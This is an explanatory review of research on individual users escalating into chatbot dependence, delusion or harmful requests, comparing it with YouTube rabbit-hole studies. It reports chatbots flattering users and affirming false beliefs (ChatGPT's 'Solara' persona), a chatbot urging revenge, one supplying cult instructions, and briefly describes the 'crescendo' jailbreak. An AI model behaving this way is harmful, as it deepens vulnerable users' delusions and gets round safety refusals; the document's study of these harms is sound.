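# Tracking whether individual users escalate into harmful dependence or delusion with chatbots

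## What does it mean for one user to escalate?

Escalation here means a lasting move by one user to a more harmful state than before. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people whose chatbot use became harmful over weeks or months. Some came to need the chatbot for comfort and let other relationships go. Others became convinced of false ideas that the chatbot had endorsed, or asked it for help with increasingly harmful things. Detecting escalation requires comparing a user's current state with their earlier ones, using their trajectory, which is the ordered record of their messages, scores or states across conversations. This comparison can show that a user changed, but it is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused the change.

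Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, gave journalists hundreds of pages of her chat logs, so her case is one of the easier ones to follow. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, she had used ChatGPT as a writing tool almost daily for about a year and a half. In April 2025 she asked it how long they had been working on stories together. It answered that it had been a year and a half, but that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer. Small already believed in past lives and wanted to know more. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), a report by NPR, gives the dates of what followed. Soon she was spending upwards of ten hours a day with a persona that called itself Solara, which described her former lives and a soulmate she was about to meet. She repeatedly asked whether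 this was real, and ChatGPT kept saying it was. On 27 April she waited on a beach at sunset, but nobody came. ChatGPT dropped the persona and apologised, then switched back to Solara's voice and wrote that the soulmate was not ready. Small still believed it, and on 24 May she waited again, at a Los Angeles bookstore. Her belief collapsed when nobody came that time either.

The two accounts disagree about how the talk of past lives began. CBS News reports that it followed Small's question, while Michigan Public reports that it started in the middle of ordinary writing. Small maintains that she never asked for a role-play.

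A safety check that reviewed each message separately would have found little here. Her opening question is harmless, and so are many of the replies when read alone, such as those giving a time and place for a date or describing what someone will be wearing. A reviewer who saw only the apology of 27 April would conclude that the system had corrected a mistake. The messages are alarming in sequence, especially because the belief persisted after an evening that should have refuted it.

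In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen chatbot models the same 30 messages, one per day, playing a stressed and sleepless man who drifts from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. By day 10, four of the models had begun to treat the conversation as a possible mental-health problem. By day 26, eleven had, and the other four never did. The verdict on most of these models therefore depends on which day the tester checks.

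### Why a long conversation differs from a short one

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Its context window is the stretch of text it can take into account. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that the original ChatGPT had room for about 3,000 words, so it soon could no longer use the start of a conversation. Some newer models have windows several hundred times larger, and several products also carry memories from one conversation into the next. The model adapts to whatever the window contains, so when the window holds weeks of shared fantasy, more fantasy is a likely continuation.

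Nicholls and colleagues tested five models using a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played a user who grew increasingly convinced that reality is a simulation. They asked each model the same questions with none of that history, with the first 50 turns, and with all of it. Three models tended to respond more dangerously as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more carefully. A short test can therefore make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it would be in a long conversation.

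The other factor is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes at least partly from training. In the usual account, described in *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), developers pay people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that score well, and raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those are true. In one test the paper cites, on mathematical and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to agree with a mistaken user about 15% of the time. In April 2025, the month Small's trouble began, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, noticeably more flattering. Her episode continued for weeks after the withdrawal, so the update can't fully explain it. Small blames a different change made that month, which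 let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations.

A chatbot can be sycophantic without praising the user. Nicholls and colleagues relay a distinction between agreement sycophancy, which is open affirmation, and perspective sycophancy, which is a quieter mirroring of the user's view of the world. A chatbot can show either one without the other. In Small's logs, when she voiced doubt, ChatGPT contradicted her and held to the story they had already built, which was also the story she hoped was true. A search of her logs for compliments would have missed this behavior.

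### Three outcomes

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort so much that the person becomes distressed without it or neglects other people. Long hours of use are not enough to show dependence, since a programmer may spend ten hours a day with a chatbot and feel no distress when it goes offline. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask about attachment, the effect on work and relationships, and how the person copes with time away from the chatbot.

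Chatbots can reinforce false beliefs that are not delusions in the medical sense. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) quotes the American diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Evidence changed Small's mind at the second attempt, so her belief arguably never met that standard, but it still took over two months of her life. A delusional spiral is a run of exchanges in which user and chatbot repeatedly affirm and elaborate a false belief. These beliefs vary a good deal. Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom CBS News also interviewed, came to think he had built a mathematical framework that could change the world.

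The third outcome is increasingly harmful requests. For example, a user who once asked for advice on a quarrel now asks how to find out where an ex-partner lives. This requires no false belief or attachment, and it may even be a technique. Nicholls and colleagues mention the "crescendo" attack, in which someone starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually, using the model's earlier answers as leverage, to obtain material it would refuse to provide if asked outright. The record of such an attack may look much like that of a person who is drifting into harmful requests.

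The outcomes can reinforce one another. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) includes scripts in which this happens. In one, a simulated user (a program or script that plays a person to test a system) names the chatbot, treats it as a soulmate and then talks of "joining" it in its world. The model under test recognised this as talk of suicide. In another, the user's questions about founding a commune turn into questions about founding a cult, and the model supplies instructions.

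Dependence, delusion and harmful requests differ in who gets hurt. Dependence mainly harms the user and the people the user neglects. A false belief harms the believer first, and then perhaps anyone the believer comes to see as an enemy. Tong and colleagues recount a case in which a chatbot told a user bent on revenge, "You should want blood." *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of stalking and domestic abuse, and of a man who allegedly killed his mother and himself after a paranoid spiral. The harm from harmful requests can fall entirely on strangers while the person making them feels well, so a questionnaire about loneliness or distress would not identify that person.

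### Messages, conversations, users and populations

Researchers studying harmful chatbot use count in four different units, and the counts can't be converted into one another. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) presents several of them together. One team found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in the logs of 19 people with delusional conversations. Another team used the conversation as its unit and examined 1.5 million of them. OpenAI counted users and found that 0.07% of those active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hospital studies count cases in a population of patients. None of these figures shows whether a particular person got worse.

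OpenAI's weekly percentage doesn't show whether the same users are affected each week. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. If they are the same people every week, the year's total is also 560,000, all of them in lasting trouble. If they are new people every week, the total is about 29 million, nearly all of whom recovered or stopped showing signs within days.

An invented example shows the difference between users. A classifier, a program that labels whether text shows some sign, flags every conversation in which a chatbot affirms a false belief. Each cell gives the number of flagged conversations out of all conversations that week.

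| User | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| Tomas | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 12 |
| Ines | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 7 |

Ruth had one worrying conversation. It may have been the most serious in the table, and if she spoke of suicide, she needed help that night, regardless of her trend. Tomas has the most flags because he talks the most, but his rate stays at one in twenty, which the classifier's errors alone could explain. Only Ines is changing relative to her own earlier level, and even for her, four weeks may be too short to tell whether the change will last.

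A company that ranked users by number of flags would put Tomas first. A company that watched only the overall rate could also be misled. In week 3, the classifier flags 5 of 70 conversations, or 7%. If Tomas had closed his account the week before, it would have flagged 2 of 10, or 20%, even with Ruth and Ines behaving exactly as they did. This is a composition effect, in which the average changes because the mix of people has changed, even though no individual's behavior has.

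### The label "AI psychosis"

News reports often call cases like these "AI psychosis". It is a popular label and no diagnostic manual contains it. It is also a loose fit. Psychosis ordinarily includes hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, and the reported cases are mostly delusions alone. Au Yeung and colleagues note that people already stretch the term to mania without psychotic symptoms and to intense emotional dependence, which has more in common with a behavioural addiction. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis", then explain that they mean "induced" descriptively and not causally, which is asking a lot of a reader. They suspect that the label mixes at least four kinds of case:

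- a primary psychotic illness that happens to take AI as its theme
- psychosis brought on by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person
- overvalued ideas that fall short of psychosis
- a mood disorder with AI-themed delusions

There is a reasonable case for making "AI psychosis" a diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that a recognised name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and let regulators collect reports, much as they do for drug side effects. They also note that the label could carry stigma, that existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, and that the phrase implies AI is the cause. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* takes the more conservative view that the cases are familiar illness in contemporary form, though with a technology that makes collusion with delusions easier. For measurement, the conservative view looks right for now, because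 a label that presupposes the cause is poorly suited to finding it.

### Three rival explanations

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a "chicken and egg" problem in an interview with López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. One of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic, but nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use might likewise be a symptom rather than a cause.

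The opposite possibility is that the chatbot changes the user. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, reports one of the clearest cases. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic and convinced that he had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, a belief that ChatGPT consistently reinforced. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. These facts rule out several other explanations, but he might have become manic without the chatbot, since no one has a history of mania before their first episode. Early mania also makes people talkative and full of projects, so some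 of the intense use may itself have been a symptom.

Or people who are already vulnerable may seek out such conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often turn to a search engine about their strange perceptions, and can now use a chatbot in the same way. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of these, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and had rarely set off new ones. The study's preprint,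 *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also reports 17 other psychotic patients who had used chatbots with no apparent ill effect.

These figures count against the idea that chatbots commonly make healthy people mentally ill. They don't show that chatbots are harmless to people who are already ill, because "worsened" is a causal judgement that raters made from clinical notes, using an unvalidated scale. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but this is weaker evidence of a causal link than it seems, because more than half of the study period also came after the release and chatbot use was spreading throughout.

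The remaining explanation is an outside cause, such as illness, bereavement or isolation, that drives both the chatting and the decline. Sarma and his colleagues treated a woman who came to believe that a chatbot could put her in touch with her dead brother. She had gone days without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants. Augustin and colleagues note that she relapsed when she returned to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotic medication, so it's unclear which change mattered. A chatbot that is available all night may also keep a person awake. Sleep loss would then be part of how the chatbot does harm, and a researcher who statistically controlled for sleep would remove some of the effect they were trying to measure.

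The explanations can all be true of one person. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. But each explanation predicts something different. If the chatbot causes the decline, giving similar people a less sycophantic one should change their outcomes. If vulnerable people seek the conversations out, signs of trouble should appear in their records before the heavy use does. If an outside cause is responsible, people with the same illness or the same loss should decline at similar rates without a chatbot. Researchers faced a version of this problem for years before chatbots became common, when they disputed whether video recommenders lead viewers to steadily more extreme material or merely serve people who were looking for it.

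## What did studies of video recommenders find about rabbit holes?

A video recommender is the program that chooses which videos a site offers a viewer next. YouTube shows its recommendations on the homepage and in a sidebar beside each video, and the top sidebar video, called "up next", plays automatically. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that leads a user to steadily more extreme material. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube's recommendations keep getting more extreme. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeats her examples, in which videos of Donald Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants and even videos about jogging led to ultramarathons.

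Researchers can't tell from a viewing history alone whether someone who ends up watching white nationalist channels followed recommendations to them or went looking for them, so they have tried to separate the two with very different methods. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers 23 studies from 2013 to 2021, whose designs and outcomes varied too much to pool their results. Five study designs account for most of the dispute.

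### Following commenters and links

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) tracked viewers through their public comments, using more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. The channels covered mainstream media and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views, the "Alt-right" promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate, and the "Alt-lite" sits somewhere between them. The researchers identified people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in a given period, then checked whether they later commented on Alt-right videos.

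About 12% of the people who commented only on milder political channels in 2017 had commented on an Alt-right video by 2018, which came to more than 60,000 people. Under 1% of those who started on mainstream media channels went on to comment on three or more Alt-right videos, compared with 3% to 4% of those who started on the milder political channels.

The 12% seems to leave out people who stopped commenting on any of the tracked channels and so, by definition, had not moved to the Alt-right ones. The 2017 group had 1.25 million members, and 60,000 is only about 5% of that. Roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had once belonged to one of the milder groups. That figure is much more alarming than the 12%, but both can be right because the milder groups had a much larger audience than the Alt-right channels.

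This design shows that particular people changed what they commented on, which is more than most audits show, but it can't show why they changed. Alt-right channels published relatively little before 2016, so some people may have moved to them simply because more of their videos were available. The design also misses people who watched without commenting.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer clicking through them at random for five steps. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the viewer reached an Alt-right channel in about 1 in 25 simulations using channel recommendations and about 1 in 2,000 using video recommendations.

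Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, also followed links, this time among nearly 800 political channels, but reached the opposite conclusion. They wrote that they "refute the popular radicalization claims" and that the algorithm favours mainstream channels. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, interpreted the same audit as showing that 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels.

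Neither link-following study gave YouTube a viewing history. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, rewrote Ledwich and Zaitsev's abstract so that it applied only to people new to the platform. This restriction is serious because YouTube adapts quickly to what a person watches. Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, had bots watch videos from children's channels in early 2022. Videos not meant for children fell from about 94% of recommendations to about 42%, with most of the change in the first three videos. An audit without a viewing history therefore measures recommendations that almost no regular viewer would get.

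### Simulated viewers

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets, which are simulated users with made-up viewing histories. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political bands ranging from very left to very right. It then opened its homepage and, after that, followed the up-next recommendations through twenty videos. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on which well-known partisans were followed by the Twitter users who shared it.

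The puppets mostly got more of what they had watched. For a very-right puppet, the first video on the homepage was very right 65.5% of the time. The videos became only slightly more extreme further along the trail, with average scores moving from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. This measure left little room for a larger change, because it averaged only videos in the puppet's band, which for the very right runs from +0.6 to +1.

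The share of recommendations from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets received at least one such recommendation. Even a 2% chance, repeated twenty times, gives roughly one-in-three odds of at least one. However, the list of problematic channels is broad and includes socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon ones, so a recommendation from the list is not always extremist.

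The team's wording changed between versions. The 2022 preprint reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", while the 2023 journal article reported the growth in problematic channels but no meaningful increase in extremity.

Sock puppet accounts isolate the recommender's contribution well because they follow its recommendations regardless of content. For the same reason, they can't show how many real people would click on the videos or whether the videos would change their minds.

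Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, made their simulated users somewhat choosier. They ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days each, in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the account's imaginary owner would care about it. If so, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it skipped ahead after a second or two. The researchers looked for drift, meaning a gradual change in the make-up of the feed, in three forms:

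- towards anything the account had shown interest in
- towards a contested topic at the expense of a neutral one, cooking
- towards one side of the contested topic

How often accounts encountered videos on a contested topic depended heavily on the topic. Thirty-two accounts began with only a contested topic but also watched cooking videos when these appeared. Over the whole run, the climate accounts encountered 6 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735, and the US politics accounts 5,117. Cooking eventually took over the climate, vaccination, and flat-earth feeds, while politics stayed at around 60% to 80% of the politics feeds. Flat-earth videos became more common at first, then gave way to cooking after about five days, so a shorter audit might have reported a rabbit hole.

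Accounts that started on one side of US politics kept receiving mostly videos from that side, but the tilt did not grow. Four accounts that watched both sides equally drifted slightly towards videos opposing right-wing politics, which the researchers think may reflect American news at the time. Contested topics faded partly because the accounts kept liking cooking videos, so an account that liked only vaccine videos might have been shown a different mix over the same two weeks.

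### Panels of real viewers

Panel studies follow the same real people over time. In 2021, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published one based on the browsing records of more than 300,000 people between 2016 and 2019. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, later summarised panel findings. On average, people's viewing of radical videos did not increase over time or during long sessions, and it closely tracked what they looked at elsewhere on the web. This suggests that people's own preferences, rather than the recommender, drove their viewing. But browsing records show only what people opened, so the researchers could not tell which YouTube recommendations viewers had ignored.

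In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record both the recommendations shown to 1,181 Americans and the videos they opened. Data collection ran from 21 July to 31 December 2020, with a median of 133 days per person. The researchers recruited extra people who had expressed racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

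They also defined exactly what counted as a rabbit hole. They sorted channels into mainstream media, "alternative", "extremist" and other, and applied four conditions in order. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to a video from an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
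| The video's channel was of a more extreme type than the one they came from | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only visits that meet all four conditions count as rabbit-hole events. In a dataset of about 1.1 million views, 0.01% is roughly a hundred visits. Events that ended on an extremist channel were even rarer. They made up 0.002% of visits and occurred among 1.0% of participants.

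The conditions are strict, and Chen and colleagues call the result a lower bound. The measure can't be used to track escalation, because it excludes anyone who already subscribes to the relevant type of channel. It detects a person's entry into extreme material but would miss a subscriber whose viewing doubled every month. It also counts single clicks, so it would include someone who watched one extremist video by accident and never returned.

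In the same data, 0.6% of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Hostile sexism, measured in a 2018 survey, predicted how much time people spent on these channels two years later. This is consistent with people bringing their attitudes to YouTube, but YouTube could also have helped form those attitudes before 2018.

### Bots that copy a real person

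The panels lack a counterfactual, meaning a record of what the same person would have watched under different conditions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to build one with bots, using viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022. The procedure went like this:

1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from one real person's browsing record.
2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with a cleared history, watched the first 60 videos in the original order. They also imitated the person's viewing times and pauses, at half length. At this point YouTube had the same evidence about all four.
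3. For the next 60 videos, one bot, the control, went on replaying what the person had actually watched.
4. The other three stopped copying. One always played the up-next video, another picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and another picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
5. The researchers scored how partisan each bot's second 60 videos were and subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the control's.

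A positive difference means the real person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The team did this for 125 viewing histories, repeating each about two and a half times on average. They chose 93 of these histories from people who watched mostly far-right news, who accounted for only about 1% of all the histories.

The gap was positive under all three rules, with a baseline of 0.029 for up next, 0.016 for the random sidebar choice and 0.047 for the homepage. Channels' scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was wider for heavier far-right viewers, growing by about 0.003 for each far-right video in the first half of the history under the up-next rule. It did not change with the number of steps the bots had taken. The most partisan viewers would therefore have watched less partisan videos if they had accepted YouTube's suggestions instead of choosing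 for themselves.

The bots also helped to explain a finding from the 2021 panel. People who watched several far-right videos in quick succession tended to watch more of them later, but the panel data could not show whether this was because YouTube responded to the burst by recommending too many similar videos. Rule-following bots that copied such a burst still drifted towards milder videos, which suggests that the burst reflected a change in the person's interests.

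In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 to 40 videos, but a few kept appearing on the homepage through all 90 videos the researchers observed.

The main comparison has a weakness, because the control bot replays the choices of someone who was using YouTube with its recommendations on the screen. It does not show what that person would have watched without a recommender. If YouTube offers fifteen videos, one of them extreme, and the person picks the extreme one, the comparison will make the recommender look mild and the viewer partisan, even though the person might never have found that video unaided. The experiment is good evidence that the recommender doesn't push passive viewers toward extreme videos, but weaker evidence about whether it makes such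 videos easier to find for people inclined to watch them. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used real people's own accounts instead of copied histories. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, participants logged in, opened an assigned video and then clicked whichever recommendation their instructions specified, for more than twenty steps. This removes the person's choices but keeps the recommendations personalized to them. Brown and colleagues found mild ideological echo chambers, which came mainly from users' own behavior. They also found rabbit holes, in the sense that YouTube kept recommending content similar to whatever the person was watching. Their 2022 working paper, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, reported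 that few people reached ideologically extreme content this way, and that all users drifted towards a narrower and moderately conservative range.

### Experiments on viewers' opinions

All of these designs measure what people watch or what YouTube offers them. Liu and colleagues instead tested whether the videos change people's opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations, and ran four randomised experiments with 8,883 people between 2021 and 2024. The topics were gun control and the minimum wage.

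In three of the experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. For half of them, three of the four suggestions agreed with the video they had just watched. The others got an even split. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched, but most of the effects on policy opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted suggestions moved conservatives by 0.03 and some moderates by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

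The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit hole directly. Researchers assigned 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable effect compared with the constant one. Moderates' views did shift slightly depending on which side the videos took, which shows that the method could detect persuasion.

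Liu and colleagues randomly assigned which videos people got, so their experiments provide the clearest evidence about cause in the dispute. But sessions in the first three experiments averaged 23 minutes, and the researchers say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, highly susceptible group. They chose ordinary policy topics partly because showing people white nationalist or anti-vaccine material would raise ethical problems, so the topics that worry people most remain untested.

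A longer experiment on another platform did find an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day trial with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's real feeds. This shifted feelings towards the opposing party by two points on a 100-point scale. Nobody knows whether the effect accumulates or fades, so the result can't be extrapolated to a year. But it makes a blanket claim that ranking has no effect on attitudes hard to defend.

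### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement about rabbit holes comes from how studies define the term, so one team may find them and another may not, even if both agree on the facts. Le Merrer and colleagues define a rabbit hole as a collapse of mainstream recommendations into a narrow, personalised set, and Brown and colleagues mean something similar. Liu and colleagues would call that a filter bubble, and reserve "rabbit hole" for suggestions that grow more extreme over time. Chen and colleagues use the term for a particular kind of click. A person who watches only videos about one conspiracy theory, none more extreme than the last, is in a rabbit hole by Le Merrer's definition but not by Liu's or Chen's.

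YouTube also changed its recommender. In 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" material, and it later claimed a 50% drop in the time people spent watching such material through recommendations. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody outside the company has checked that figure against viewing data. Most of the reassuring studies, including theirs, the counterfactual bots and the randomised experiments, came after the change, so they can't show that the earlier system was harmless. The people most open to extreme material may also have found it before 2019 and subscribed. A study in 2020 would then find committed subscribers and few new recruits, even if the recommender had originally introduced those subscribers to the material.

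For the earlier period, the evidence shows that commenters migrated but not why, and the 2016–2019 panel found no average increase but had no record of the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that testing the old algorithm would require rebuilding YouTube as it was, which they consider impossible. Liu and colleagues partly address this by making their suggestions more slanted than YouTube's current ones. They still found little short-term change in opinion, so even a worse recommender might not persuade many people in half an hour. The old algorithm's effect on a few people over several years probably can't be determined now.

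Averages can also hide individual escalation. If 99 people watch slightly milder videos each month and one descends into extremism, the average may improve. The bot study examined heavy far-right viewers separately, but they were already extreme, whereas escalation concerns people who are becoming extreme. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) examines escalation more directly by studying real participants whose views became more extreme. Starting with people who changed is a good way to learn how change happens, but on its own it is little help in estimating how common the change is, as the 40% and the 5% from the comment data illustrate.

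The combined evidence makes it unlikely that YouTube's recommender has been pushing large numbers of ordinary viewers towards extremism since 2019. It leaves open whether the recommender has harmed a small number of susceptible people over long periods, because none of the five designs was well suited to detecting such harm.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chen and colleagues could measure how rarely YouTube led people to extremist videos only because they saved what it showed as well as what people clicked. A chat log records both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies by default. Researchers should also save the version of the model behind each reply, because chatbots change as abruptly as YouTube did, and outsiders may have no way to test a model once its developer withdraws it. Chatbot studies may also need large samples, because a small share of users did most of the extremist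 viewing on YouTube. If serious chatbot harm were equally concentrated, a panel of a thousand users would include only about six of the people who account for most of it, and their harm would be hard to see in an average over the whole panel.

Counterfactual bots are harder to use with chatbots. A bot can play the next video in a person's watch history regardless of what YouTube recommends, but each message in a conversation responds to the one before. If a researcher replayed Micky Small's messages to a more cautious chatbot, and it said on the first day that Solara was fictional, her next recorded message would no longer make sense. Researchers who test chatbots therefore often rely on simulated users that write new replies, and must then ask whether a real person would have replied that way.

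The reassuring results apply least to chatbots. A recommender selects from existing videos, and Liu and colleagues found that the recommendations after an extreme video tended to be slightly more moderate, as one would expect if there is more moderate material to draw on. A chatbot writes new content in reply to the user, so existing material doesn't limit how far it can follow one person's idea. ChatGPT could describe Small's former lives to her even if nobody had ever made a video about them. She could also tell it her doubts and get an answer, which a video can't give. This flexibility can help as well as harm, since a chatbot can carefully object to the exact false belief a user holds.

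The system's influence is also harder to separate from the user's preferences in a chat. On YouTube, suggestions and clicks are separate events that researchers can count. In a chat, the user and the chatbot build on each other's messages, so after a few hundred exchanges it may be impossible to tell whose idea something was. The recommender studies' main shortcut was to label a few hundred channels once and apply each channel's label to all its videos. Researchers can't do this with a chatbot, which has no channels, so someone has to judge the messages themselves.

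## How are dependence, delusion and harmful requests scored?

Researchers can give users the same questionnaire every few weeks, or they can run a classifier over their messages. A questionnaire can cover feelings and offline habits that never come up in a chat, but its accuracy depends on the person's honesty and insight. A classifier can label every message a person has sent, including those from before anyone was worried, but it can use only the text. Harmful requests mostly have to be scored by classifiers, because few people will report on a questionnaire that they asked a chatbot how to find an ex-partner.

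### Questionnaires

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used both methods in a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. To measure emotional dependence, they took the "craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale, which concerns relationships between people, and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. The items cover distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. An invented example is "I feel uneasy on days when I can't talk to it", which the user rates from 1 to 5. The team also used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which measures compulsive use that damages other parts of life. An item might be "I have tried to cut down and failed". The craving items don't cover neglect of other people, which is another form emotional dependence can take, so the trial included a separate scale of contact with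 friends and family.

After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45, where 1 is the lowest possible, so most people had little room to improve. People who start with high scores tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed, because an unusually high score is partly due to chance. The trial also didn't measure dependence before the first week of use, so anyone who became dependent within days would have looked as if they had started out that way.

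People may also feel better while their situation is getting worse. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer who began using a chatbot for support with her marriage. Over several months, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she came to believe that her husband was secretly writing its replies. Early on, she reported a better mood and did not think she had a problem, so a questionnaire about distress would have shown an improvement.

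Researchers also disagree about what their scales measure. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. One study treated dependence as a form of behavioural addiction, while another held that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A third set out to study "reliance" but actually studied emotional bonding, and a fourth used "problematic use" to mean plagiarism and cheating. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether anyone changed. The thresholds for dependence can also be very low. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey that found "light to moderate dependence" in 76% of 1,000 users, which is too broad a label to help find the few who are in trouble.

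### Attachment, addiction or neither

*Human-AI attachment* sets out the classic psychological definition of attachment, which requires more than fondness. An attached person seeks out the attachment figure for comfort when upset, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when separated from it. Some scholars complain that chatbot researchers use the word too loosely and should keep to this definition.

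*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Only the replacement of human contact is plainly a warning sign. A total score could rise because a user came to think that chatbots deserve respect, so researchers tracking harm should look at each part separately. The editorial suggests that what matters is whether a person can adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, but nobody has yet tested this hypothesis.

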